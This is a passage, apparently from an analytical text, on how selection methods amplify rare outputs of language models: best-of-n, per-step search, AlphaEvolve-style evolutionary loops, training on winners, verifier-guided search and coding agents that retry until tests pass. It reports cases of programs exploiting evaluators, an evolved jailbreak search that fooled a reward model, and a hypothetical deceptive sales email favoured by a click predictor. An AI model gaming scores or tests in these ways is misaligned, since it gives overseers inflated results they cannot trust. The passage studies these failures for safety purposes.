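A policy's support is every output with a probability above zero. Selection can only return outputs in the support, but this rules out very little for a language model. The formula that turns the network's scores into next-word probabilities never gives exactly zero, so any text has some chance of appearing unless the software drops unlikely words before sampling.

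The main practical concern is which improbable kinds of output are likely to appear among the drafts. A shop that draws 1,000 drafts will seldom see a kind of email with a probability much below 1 in 1,000. Any particular wording of a 200-word email is far less likely than that, yet every draw produces one. The shop should therefore consider how often the model writes an email that invents a problem with an order, in any wording.

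### Choosing at every step

Suppose an answer has ten steps and a developer has enough compute to generate forty steps. The developer can generate four complete answers and choose once among them, or choose at every step by generating four candidates, keeping the best, and continuing from it.

| | One choice among 4 complete answers | A choice among 4 candidates at each of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
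| Steps generated | 40 | 40 |
| Scores needed | 4 | 40 |
| Largest possible increase in an answer's probability | 4 times | 4^10, or about a million times |
| Largest possible KL divergence | 0.64 nats | 6.4 nats |

The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. Choosing among four candidates at each step can multiply that step's probability by up to 4, so over ten steps the answer's probability can rise by a factor of about a million. KL divergence is an average of logarithms, so it adds across steps, reaching only 6.4 nats after ten steps of 0.64 nats each. A developer who chose once among complete answers would have to draw about a million of them to allow the same increase in probability.

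Beirami and colleagues prove that if a system selects among n candidates for each block of text, its KL divergence is at most the average number of blocks times (log n − (n−1)/n). This bound holds however the system scores unfinished answers. The average is over the answers that the system returns, so a scorer that prefers long answers increases the number of selections.

Choosing at every step also raises the score faster. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) explains why, for scores that add up over the parts of an answer. In a long answer, the good and bad parts mostly cancel out, so nearly all complete answers score close to the average. The number of drafts needed to find one that stands out grows exponentially with length. If the ten steps have independent normal scores with a standard deviation of 1, the best of four complete answers averages 3.3 points above the mean.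 Choosing the best of four at every step gains 10.3 points, which would otherwise take about 1,000 complete answers. The advantage seems smaller in practice. Beirami and colleagues report similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with about a tenth of the candidates.

Few outputs come near the millionfold limit, because an output has to be improbable at every step and the scorer has to rank each of its steps first. For example, if each of an answer's ten steps has a probability of 1 in 10, the policy writes that answer once in 10 billion draws. If the scorer always ranks the answer's steps first, sampling four candidates per step raises that to once in 43,000, an increase of about 230,000 times. If the scorer ranks one of the ten steps last, that step is selected only when all four candidates take it, and the overall increase drops to 67 times.

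The effect also depends on whether an output's improbability comes from one step or many. Only the subject line of "Problem with your order" is unusual, and the rest of the email follows naturally from it. Choosing at every step therefore raises the email's probability from 1 in 1,000 to at most 1 in 250, the same limit as best-of-4. The outputs that gain most are those that become strange through many slightly unusual steps, such as an email that gets a little more alarming with each sentence. Someone who compared each sentence only with the one before might notice nothing wrong.

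*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports KL bounds for a method that selects after every 16 tokens (words or word fragments). The bound was 2.9 nats with 2 candidates per block and 27.7 with 16. A single choice among 16 complete answers can't exceed 1.8 nats, and a single choice would need about three trillion complete answers to reach a bound of 27.7. The method's worst-case reward across several objectives rose from 0.68 to 1.27. Going from 8 candidates to 16 contributed only 0.14 of that increase but added 9.6 nats to the bound.

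A huge bound doesn't imply harm, either. The simulated robots described earlier could select among 75 candidates 40 times in one episode, so the bound is a factor of about 10^75. But their safety record did not get worse on average.

This kind of drift doesn't carry over to the next request, which starts again from the original distribution because the policy and the prompt stay fixed. A developer who wants a tighter limit can select less often. For example, splitting the ten steps into two blocks of five, with four candidates for each block, limits the factor to 16.

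### Feeding winners back to the model

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps the model fixed and changes its prompt. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used it to look for programs that solve mathematical problems. It needs an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and scores the result. One cycle goes like this:

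1. FunSearch takes two earlier programs from its database, favouring high scorers, and puts them in a prompt with the better one second.
2. It adds the heading of a third program, and the language model writes the rest.
3. The evaluator runs the new program. FunSearch discards it if it runs too long or produces invalid output, and otherwise stores it with its score.

FunSearch divides its database into separate populations called islands. It periodically empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. With about a million samples, it found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any such set known before.

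Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, as needing only thousands of samples. It rewrites files of up to hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines. Its prompts contain several earlier programs and can include their scores and instructions generated by the model. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires.

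The n-fold bound doesn't cover such a loop because it assumes that each of the n draws has the same probability of producing a given output. That probability changes once a winner is in the prompt. A program that the model would practically never write from scratch may be a likely edit of one in its prompt. AlphaEvolve's matrix result took 15 mutations of the starting code. Suppose each had a 1 in 100 chance of appearing when the previous version was in the prompt. Without selection, all 15 would appear in a row once in 10^30 attempts, while a loop that keeps each improvement would need about 1,500 drafts. As with choosing at every step, this works only if the evaluator scores each intermediate version above the last.

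The number of samples is therefore a poor measure of selection pressure here. AlphaEvolve went further than FunSearch with roughly a thousandth of the samples, although it also used better models. The count can also leave out most of the search. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. When they only wanted a good construction, they had it evolve search programs that each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. One call to the model could start a search through millions of constructions that the model never wrote.

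How much the feedback adds to the score depends on the task and the model. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) replayed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks and compared the results with programs that the same model wrote independently from the task description alone. One evolutionary attempt used about six times as many tokens as an independent one, because its prompt included earlier programs. When both approaches used the same number of tokens, evolution's advantage was 5 per cent or less in 12 of 15 combinations of method and task. It was 23 to 28 per cent in the other three, all on a geometry problem where editing a good program kept raising the score. These margins are probably too low, since evolution was still improving when the comparison ended and independent sampling had nearly levelled off. With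 a different model on three of the tasks, the average advantage was 30 per cent.

One task asked for a program to schedule 300 transactions efficiently. The winning program scheduled only three of them but scored about five times as high as independent sampling did. In the worst run, the top 69 programs all used this trick. After Oved and colleagues removed such programs, evolution's advantage over independent sampling on that task fell to between 2 and 4 per cent.

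It isn't clear that feedback made this exploit easier to find. The exploit took over 3 of 120 runs of 200 programs each, so the search found it about once per 8,000 programs. The independent pool also had 8,000 programs, and at the same rate it would contain no such program more than a third of the time. But the loop clearly multiplied the exploit once it had one copy. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how a program with an inflated score dominates the choice of parents and its descendants fill the population, which makes further search pointless.

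Other loops have had the same problem. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit verifiers that checked a condition only approximately, for instance by testing whether a function was positive at a limited number of points. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, mentions programs that exploited the evaluation function by returning an unexpected type of data. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2024 case in which researchers evolved prompts to make a language model give unsafe answers and used a reward model to estimate how unsafe each answer was. The search found prompts that did this, but it also found prompts that led the reward model to misclassify safe answers as unsafe. A judge that compared answers with each other was more robust.

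Nothing in these loops limits the distance from the original policy, so the evaluator has to be the safeguard. In the study by Oved and colleagues, the evaluators for two mathematical tasks checked each program's output for validity, and none of the 240 winning programs on those tasks was an exploit. Novikov and colleagues rounded matrix entries to whole or half numbers so that a near miss could not pass as an exact solution. If the evaluator can't be fooled, the user hopes for outputs far from anything the model would normally write.

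Few goals outside mathematics and programming allow that kind of evaluator, and nobody can write one for a good sales email. As a fallback, *Effective Harness Engineering* proposes having a second AI agent read each program and exclude suspected exploits from the parents used to generate new programs. This should slow the spread of exploits, but the second agent is also an imperfect scorer, and an exploit that gets past both it and the evaluator will still spread.

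### Training on the winners

Developers can also put the result of selection into the model's weights. In expert iteration, a developer draws several outputs for each request, trains the model on the best, and repeats the process with the new model. Programs that learn Go by playing against themselves use a version of this loop. Best-of-n distillation trains a model to reproduce the best-of-n distribution, so that the developer needs to draw only one output instead of n. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta trained its language model Llama 2 on best-of-n outputs in this way.

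*BOND* (2024) points out that the effects of these rounds compound. Keeping the best of N outputs from a policy that already imitates best-of-N gives the same distribution as best-of-N² from the original policy. A score at quantile u of the original policy is at quantile u^N after one round and (u^N)^N = u^(N²) after two. After M rounds, the model imitates best-of-N^M.

Ten rounds with four drafts each are thus equivalent to choosing the best of 4^10 drafts, about a million, the same number as in the ten-step example. The limit is much easier to reach here because every round ranks complete outputs by the same score. An output that ranks first in one round ranks first in all of them, so the very top outputs become about a million times as likely. The KL divergence can reach 12.9 nats, twice the limit for the ten-step answer.

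The table applies this to the deceptive boot email, assuming that the click predictor always ranks that email first and that each round of training reproduces the best-of-4 distribution exactly.

| Rounds of training | Equivalent number of drafts from the original policy | Chance that a single draft is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 256 | 23% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 64% |
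| 6 | 4,096 | 98% |

Even if the shop stops selecting after six rounds, nearly every email will still be deceptive. The policy is no longer moderate, so a safety test of the original model would not help in judging the current one.

Real training is less exact. It doesn't directly raise the probability of an output that is never sampled, although training on similar selected outputs can make it more likely. *BOND* uses a small n in each round and trains the model towards the best-of-n version of an "anchor", an earlier policy that it updates as training proceeds. *Faster WIND* (2024) describes this update as an exponential moving average. Keeping n small makes training more stable but doesn't limit the total amount of selection, which keeps growing as long as the anchor moves.

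One way to slow the damage is to collect fresh judgements of the new policy's outputs between rounds and train a new scorer on them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning, where their fitted curve for true quality is R = d(α − β log d), with d again the square root of the KL divergence. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k with a new reward model, the gains add up to

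k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Fresh data therefore add β·d·log k to the predicted quality. Taken literally, the formula implies that four rounds would make quality peak four times as far from the original policy and four times as high. Gao and colleagues assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and they expect the result to fail beyond some number of rounds. New data also don't reduce the losses already included in α, such as losses from ordinary noise.

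Simulations with a gold reward model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) are consistent with this (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Overoptimization decreased with each round as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Starting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, though it left less room for optimization. It also prevents the multiplication in the table, because every round starts from the same moderate policy and uses a better reward model.

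The fresh judgements have to come from outside the loop. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites work in which models that relied only on their own reward signals often failed to become reliable judges, and it warns that a policy and a scorer that adapt to each other can end up sharing the same errors. The judgements also have to measure the right thing. If the shop mails its winning emails and retrains the predictor on the resulting clicks, the new predictor will still rate "Problem with your order" highly, because customers do click on it. Only data on sales and unsubscriptions would lower that score.

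## Verifier-guided search on reasoning problems

Unlike a sales email, a mathematics problem has a right answer, so researchers can measure exactly how often selection finds it. The scorer in these experiments is usually a verifier, and the results depend on what it judges and how early the system acts on its scores.

### What the verifier judges

Some verifiers learn from final answers alone. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems and trained such a verifier. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a language model and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. These labels are easy to produce, but a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning is labelled correct.

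Training a step verifier requires a label for every line of working. People can mark whether each line is correct, or a program can have the model finish the solution several times from that line and count how often it gets the right answer. A verifier trained on correctness labels may give a high score to a line that only restates the problem, because the line is correct even though it brings the solution no closer. A verifier trained on completions instead estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that line.

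### Reranking and voting

Reranking is best-of-n with a verifier as the scorer. Majority voting needs no verifier and returns the final answer that the most solutions reach. In weighted voting, each solution's vote counts in proportion to its verifier score.

Suppose a model writes five solutions. Three give the answer 18, with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and two give 24, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Reranking returns 24 because the solution with the top score gives that answer. Majority voting returns 18 by three votes to two, and so does weighted voting, by 1.2 to 1.0.

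Rare answers are much less likely to win under voting than under reranking. As the number of solutions grows, an answer's share of the weighted vote becomes proportional to its probability times its average score. A wrong answer that appears once in 1,000 solutions and always scores a perfect 1 would therefore lose by 120 to 1 to a correct answer that appears 30 per cent of the time with an average score of 0.4. Reranking 1,000 solutions would return the wrong answer 63 per cent of the time. For the same reason, voting can't find a correct answer that the model seldom reaches. Voting also works only if different solutions can arrive at the same answer, so a shop can't use it to choose among a thousand different emails.

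When Cobbe and colleagues ranked solutions with a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then fell. They suggest that larger searches are more likely to find incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. Taking a majority vote among only the top-ranked solutions helped. The best number to include was three to five out of 100 solutions, and about 30 out of 3,200, or roughly the top 1 per cent.

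Reranking still improved performance substantially. With 100 solutions per problem, the 6-billion-parameter model and its verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model trained only to write solutions. These models are old, but the decline also appeared in 2026, when the reward model that Yu, Wu and Block tested on the same problem set lost accuracy when choosing from 512 drafts.

### Searching through partial solutions

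Reranking and voting wait until the solutions are complete, whereas beam search uses the verifier along the way. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested a version that works like this with a budget of 16:

1. The model writes 16 possible first steps, and the verifier scores them.
2. The program keeps the top four and discards the rest.
3. The model writes four possible next steps for each survivor, which makes 16 candidates again.
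4. The program repeats the scoring and discarding until the solutions are complete or it has done 40 rounds. It then takes a weighted vote among the final answers.

Beam search favours high scores much more strongly than reranking 16 finished solutions does, because the effect of selecting at every step compounds. Lookahead search extends beam search by having the model continue each candidate for a few steps before the verifier scores it. Monte Carlo tree search keeps the whole tree of partial solutions, so it can return to a branch it passed over earlier, which beam search would have discarded. It repeatedly picks a promising branch, adds new steps, has the model complete the solution, and uses the result's score to update the average score of every step on that path.

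Snell and colleagues compared reranking (with a weighted vote), beam search and lookahead search on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and budgets of up to 256 solutions. Beam search was clearly ahead at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind reranking. Lookahead search generally did worst at a given budget.

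This average combines very different results for easy and hard problems. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse with a larger budget, but reranking did not. On the next two levels, beam search was consistently better than reranking, and on the hardest level no method made much progress. They suggest that the verifier is mostly right about easy problems, so optimizing harder for its scores mainly amplifies its mistakes. On harder problems, they argue, the model rarely writes a correct solution without guidance. Some solutions produced by search ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

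Choosing the method to suit the problem's difficulty nearly beat reranking with a quarter of the computation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. That figure excludes the computation needed to estimate the difficulty. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) likewise found that the best method depends on the model, the step verifier and the problem's difficulty. With a well-chosen method, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a set of MATH problems.

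Other results suggest that much of this benefit comes from selection rather than from searching step by step. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested one 7-billion-parameter model and its step verifier on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7 per cent, beam search at most 71.9 and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2. These differences were not statistically significant, but both kinds of search generated considerably more text than best-of-8. A method that always extended the highest-scoring partial solution, however far along it was, scored 46.0 per cent.

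At least one of the eight solutions was correct 79.8 per cent of the time, so the verifier was failing to pick out correct solutions that were available. Its scores were also less reliable earlier in a solution. Their correlation with a correct final answer was about 0.5 near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search has to rely on those early scores, whereas best-of-8 can use the final one.

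### How search loses its lead

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested how well beam search performs as it gets larger. They used two 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and MATH, with two kinds of verifier. One estimated the chance of reaching a correct answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct. They compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes the same number of complete solutions with no verifier. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution was correct.

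With one solution per problem, search was far ahead, leading by more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K with the step-correctness verifier. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind there, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, search with the success estimates fell behind at only 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

The table gives search's lead over plain sampling, in percentage points, for one of the models on MATH problems. For the "unfamiliar" rows, the training data left out all problems of that level.

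| Difficulty of problem | Success estimates: 1 solution | Success estimates: 32 solutions | Step correctness: 1 solution | Step correctness: 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
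| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With 32 solutions, search lost the most ground on hard problems, where a developer would most want it to help. Unfamiliar problems increased the loss by 6 to 9 points with the success estimates, but by only 1 or 2 with the step-correctness verifier.

Comparing the methods by number of complete solutions favors search, because search wrote eight candidates for every step it kept and so produced far more text per solution than plain sampling. At equal computation, it would probably have lost its lead sooner. But coverage overstates how useful plain sampling is, because a user with 32 different answers still has to work out which one is right. The results on coverage therefore don't contradict Snell and colleagues, who found that search helped on fairly hard problems when they judged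 only the answer the system finally chose.

### Losing good answers and promoting bad ones

Most of the failures came from discarding good partial solutions. Yu, Li and Wang examined searches that used the success estimates to choose which 8 of 64 candidates to keep at each step. They called a candidate valid if the model reached the right answer from it in at least one of several attempts. In 77 to 89 per cent of failed searches, the program had valid candidates at some step but kept none of them.

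The program can easily lose every valid candidate even when no candidate scores especially high. If 3 of the 64 candidates are valid and the verifier scores at random, the program loses all three about two-thirds of the time. Yu, Li and Wang also tried drawing the survivors at random, giving higher-scoring candidates better odds. At their most random setting, where the scores hardly mattered, the program kept at least one valid candidate more often than with strict ranking, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 on both unfamiliar levels. One possible reason is that the top-ranked candidates often share the same mistake, while a random draw is more varied. The test covered individual selection steps, so it doesn't establish how many more problems a complete search would solve.

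Discarding every valid path is a different failure from exploiting the verifier, which means promoting bad answers that the verifier overrates, such as the repetitive solutions that Snell and colleagues found. One ranking error can cause both failures, since an overrated step can displace a valid one. But only exploitation fits the argument that selection turns a moderate policy into a maximizer of a flawed score, because a search that prunes too much can just be bad at finding high-quality answers. Keeping more candidates makes pruning less damaging but gives the verifier more chances to overrate a bad one.

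*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) analyses how verifiers overrate the steps that beam search selects. This winner's curse applies at every selection and gets worse with more candidates and more noise. As in best-of-n, the overrating doesn't by itself make the selected steps worse than unselected ones, unless the verifier overrates bad steps more than good ones.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that separates the two failures. It tests many methods with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and a step verifier trained on mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH, which is within the verifier's training domain, and on three kinds of problem outside mathematics.

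| Method | MATH | Science | Common sense | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unselected answer | 70.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
| Majority vote of 25 | 76.5 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| Weighted vote of 25 | 80.5 | 67.0 | 49.8 | 56.2 |
| Beam search by step correctness, top path | 77.4 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 |
| Beam search by step correctness, vote among final paths | 78.4 | 62.1 | 46.7 | 56.6 |
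| Beam search by estimated success, top path | 80.1 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 |

Outside mathematics, the top path from beam search did worse than a single unselected answer, although it used far more computation. A vote among the five surviving paths did better than the single answer. The verifier must often have ranked a wrong path above a correct one that had survived pruning, so overrating wrong paths was a bigger problem than pruning correct ones.

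The same verifier was useful when the system relied on it less. Using its scores to weight votes worked better than plain majority voting on every kind of problem, though only barely on the logic puzzles. Beam search also did much better with estimates of success than with step-correctness scores. Fadeeva and colleagues note that a model can get high step-correctness scores by restating the problem or listing its conditions without adopting a useful strategy.

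Their own method combines both scores. The model proposes a next step, and the program accepts it with a probability that depends on the scores, trying at most five proposals. It builds five solutions this way and takes a majority vote. At the best of four settings, the method averaged 63.1 per cent over five sets of problems, compared with 59.4 for the weighted vote of 25. On smaller samples, beam search by step correctness got worse on science questions once it had three paths with three candidates each, while the new method was more stable.

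All the answers in that study came from models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, which are very small by 2026 standards. The strongest current models make fewer mistakes, and those mistakes may be harder for a verifier to catch. These numbers are therefore a poor basis for predicting how much such models gain or lose from search.

### When checking is easier than finding

Selection works much better when a system can check an answer against independent evidence. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. In one question, the agent must identify a 1992 video game from clues about the first, third and fifth games in its series. One clue is that the fifth game was the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the game could take a very long search, but checking a proposed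 title only requires looking up each clue.

The verifier was the same kind of agent as the searcher, instructed to check a proposed answer and rate its confidence. On BrowseComp, a set of search questions, the open model GLM-4.5 used about 75 searches to find an answer and 18 to check one. A majority vote among 8 attempts got 35.7 per cent right. Raising the number of attempts to 32 took about 560 more searches and got 40.8 per cent. Weighting the original 8 votes by the verifier's confidence took about 100 more searches and got 45 per cent. With a sample of 100 questions, the gap between 40.8 and 45 could be chance, but a second model, K2, showed the same pattern. Its accuracy rose from around 10 per cent to 15.2 per cent with about 370 more searches, or to 18 per cent with a verifier and about 77 more searches.

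Zeng and colleagues then combined longer searches, more attempts and repeated checking. The table gives the results for GLM-4.5 on three sets of questions.

| Questions | Searches to find an answer | Searches to check one | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 75.3 | 18.0 | 19% | 54% |
| BrowseComp in Chinese | 48.3 | 9.0 | 27% | 49% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 17.4 | 10.6 | 58% | 66% |

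Accuracy improved least on GAIA, where checking an answer instead of finding one saved the least effort. This is expected if easy checking drives the gains, although GAIA also had less room for improvement. Zeng and colleagues did not use a verifier on a fourth set because finding and checking answers were about equally hard.

A check that takes little compute can still be wrong. This one may be harder to exploit than an ordinary reward model because it looks up facts that the proposed answer can't change, whereas a reward model typically scores only the text. The largest pools had 32 attempts per question, so the study doesn't rule out a decline in performance with many more.

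*Marco DeepResearch* (2026) describes a web research agent that tests each candidate answer with fixed rules and with the agent itself as judge. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that verifiers improve with finer scoring scales, repeated evaluation and separate criteria, and that better verification improves best-of-n on long tasks. Both use extra computation to improve the scoring, which is a way to benefit from more selection without just selecting more strongly on the same flawed scores.

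Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Zeng and colleagues give the example of software, which may be fairly simple to write but very hard to prove free of security holes. A model can also write the boot email in seconds, but the shop may need months to learn whether it has annoyed customers.

### Proof checkers

Mathematical proofs can be checked with almost no room for error. Lean is a programming language for writing them, and its core program confirms that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules of logic. If a proof passes, with no gaps and no extra axioms, the theorem is true as stated, however strange the proof looks and however many attempts failed before it.

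Suppose a model writes a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts, and a proof checker identifies the valid ones. The chance of at least one valid proof is 63 per cent with 1,000 attempts and 99 per cent with about 4,600. These are the same odds as for the deceptive boot email when a click predictor always ranks it first. In both cases, selection turns a rare output of a moderate policy into the usual result, whether that output is a deception or a correct proof.

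Coverage is also the right measure of success in theorem proving. Yu, Li and Wang point out that it is the same as accuracy there, because the proof checker will identify any attempt that works. Their warning about pruning still applies when an imperfect verifier guides the search, since the verifier may discard every route to a valid proof. The system then wastes computation and returns no proof, but it does not present an invalid proof as valid.

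The weak point is the statement of the theorem. A person or a model has to translate it from ordinary mathematics into Lean, and the checker doesn't test whether the translation matches the intended meaning. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 is 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives zero. Someone who forgets these conventions can write a theorem that is much easier to prove than the intended one. If the assumptions contradict each other, any theorem follows from them. The more attempts a system makes, the more likely it is to find a proof that uses such a mistake, and the checker will accept it. A mathematician therefore needs to read the formal statement carefully, but only once, however many attempts the system makes.

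## Agents that retry until a check passes

Most software is checked with a test suite, which is a weaker check than a proof checker. The suite runs the code on a few chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, often write some code, run the tests, and revise the code until all the tests pass.

An agent that retries until a check passes is structurally a satisficer with a fixed threshold, like the shop that sends the first email to reach a set click rate.

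### What the loop selects for

Suppose the boot shop asks an agent to fix its checkout page, which sometimes applies a discount twice. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right and passes the tests, and q the chance that it is wrong but still passes, perhaps because it works only for the prices in the tests. Assume for now that every attempt starts fresh, with the same p and q.

Each attempt ends the loop with probability p + q. Whichever attempt that turns out to be, the chance that the accepted code is wrong is

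q/(p + q)

The number of retries doesn't appear in this formula. Retries only raise the chance that the loop accepts something, which is 1 − (1 − p − q)^N after N attempts. The table uses q = 1 per cent throughout.

| Chance that an attempt is right and passes (p) | Share of accepted work that is wrong | Something accepted after 1 attempt | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 31% | 98% | almost 100% |
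| 1% | 50% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 0 (the agent can't solve the task) | 100% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The same number of wrong attempts pass the tests in each row, so the reliability of a pass depends on the task as well as on the tests. The loop also selects most strongly on the tasks the agent is least able to do, because passes are rarest there and any fixed threshold selects most strongly where passes are rare.

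In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the same result as a ceiling on success. However many attempts the agent makes, its chance of ending with correct code can't exceed p/(p + q). Once one attempt has passed, further attempts are no more likely to be right than that one. On a set of competition programming problems, stopping at the first pass gave nearly the same success rate as using up a fixed number of attempts and picking a passing one at random, and it saved 5 to 25 per cent of the budget.

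As the attempt limit rises, the share of accepted fixes that are wrong stays constant for a single task but grows over a mixed batch. Suppose the shop has 100 tasks, with 60 in the first row of the table, 20 in the second and 20 in the third. One attempt at each gives about 19 accepted fixes, 5 per cent of them wrong. With up to ten attempts the shop accepts 64 fixes, 9 per cent of them wrong, and with up to 100 it accepts 90, 26 per cent of them wrong. Between the tenth attempt and the hundredth, the loop adds about 8 correct fixes and 18 wrong ones, because the easy tasks have already passed the check.

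Rerunning the check is worse than rerunning the agent. Some tests are flaky: they pass or fail partly by chance, for example because a server was slow. If faulty code passes such a test 5 per cent of the time, a pipeline that reruns the test up to ten times will accept the code 40 per cent of the time, even though nobody has changed it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes this as best-of-n selection against the pipeline's own noise and recommends recording how many attempts each pass took.

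### Resampling against unit tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested independent attempts on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems with a few tests each. Extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests. The researchers counted a program as accepted if it passed the original tests and as correct if it also passed the extended ones. The models ranged from small open ones, such as Vicuna 7B, to GPT-4o. Each generated at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

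Among the programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were more often wrong, and the error rate fell roughly linearly as a model's single-attempt accuracy rose. This limits how far a weak model can catch up, because even with unlimited retries its accuracy can only reach the share of its passing programs that are correct. For several of the models, that share was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single, unfiltered attempt, so no number of retries would have let them match it.

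The wrong programs that Stroebl and colleagues inspected look like ordinary mistakes. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also cut off everything after the decimal point, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Each program was written without knowledge of how earlier attempts had failed, so selection alone was enough to get wrong programs accepted when they happened to fit the tests.

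The researchers also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if wrong code does damage. They assigned a benefit of 1 to accepting a correct program, a penalty to accepting a wrong one, and 0 if no program passed. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models whose results they plotted, even with no penalty for computation.

Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B explains why the best number is so low. In it, 58 per cent of problems are easy, and the language model gets them right 87 per cent of the time. The other 42 per cent are hard, and it gets them right 13 per cent of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following results for 100 problems.

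| Attempt | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 55.9 | 11.0 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| 3rd | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 4th | 1.6 | 2.5 |

After the first attempt, 83 per cent of the problems still in the loop are hard. If a wrong program costs as much as a correct one earns, the developer should stop after two attempts. If it costs ten times as much, even the first attempt loses more than it gains.

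The low numbers don't hold for every model. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of wrong programs rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, so more attempts were worthwhile, especially when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. All these models are old, and current ones would solve the problems easily. The formula still applies to tasks that are hard for a current model, provided the tests miss some errors.

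Tests for real software can miss errors. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects, in which an agent has to write a patch (a change to existing code) that fixes a reported fault. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half the problems. The new tests rejected 19.78 per cent of the top 30 agents' previously accepted patches, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent. If the new tests reject only faulty patches, about one in five accepted patches was wrong. An earlier analysis, cited in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), found that scores were 6.2 percentage points too high on average. SWE-bench normally hides its tests from the agents, so these figures measure how much the tests miss when agents have not revised their code against them.

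Better models don't make weak tests safe. Iyengar measured a different rate, the share of a model's wrong programs that pass the original HumanEval tests. It rose from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna 7B to 31 per cent for GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. This is compatible with the result that strong models' accepted work is more often correct, because strong models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10 per cent of the time, a strong one is right 90 per cent of the time, and the tests accept all correct code. At Iyengar's rates, 12 per cent of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, against 3 per cent of the strong model's.

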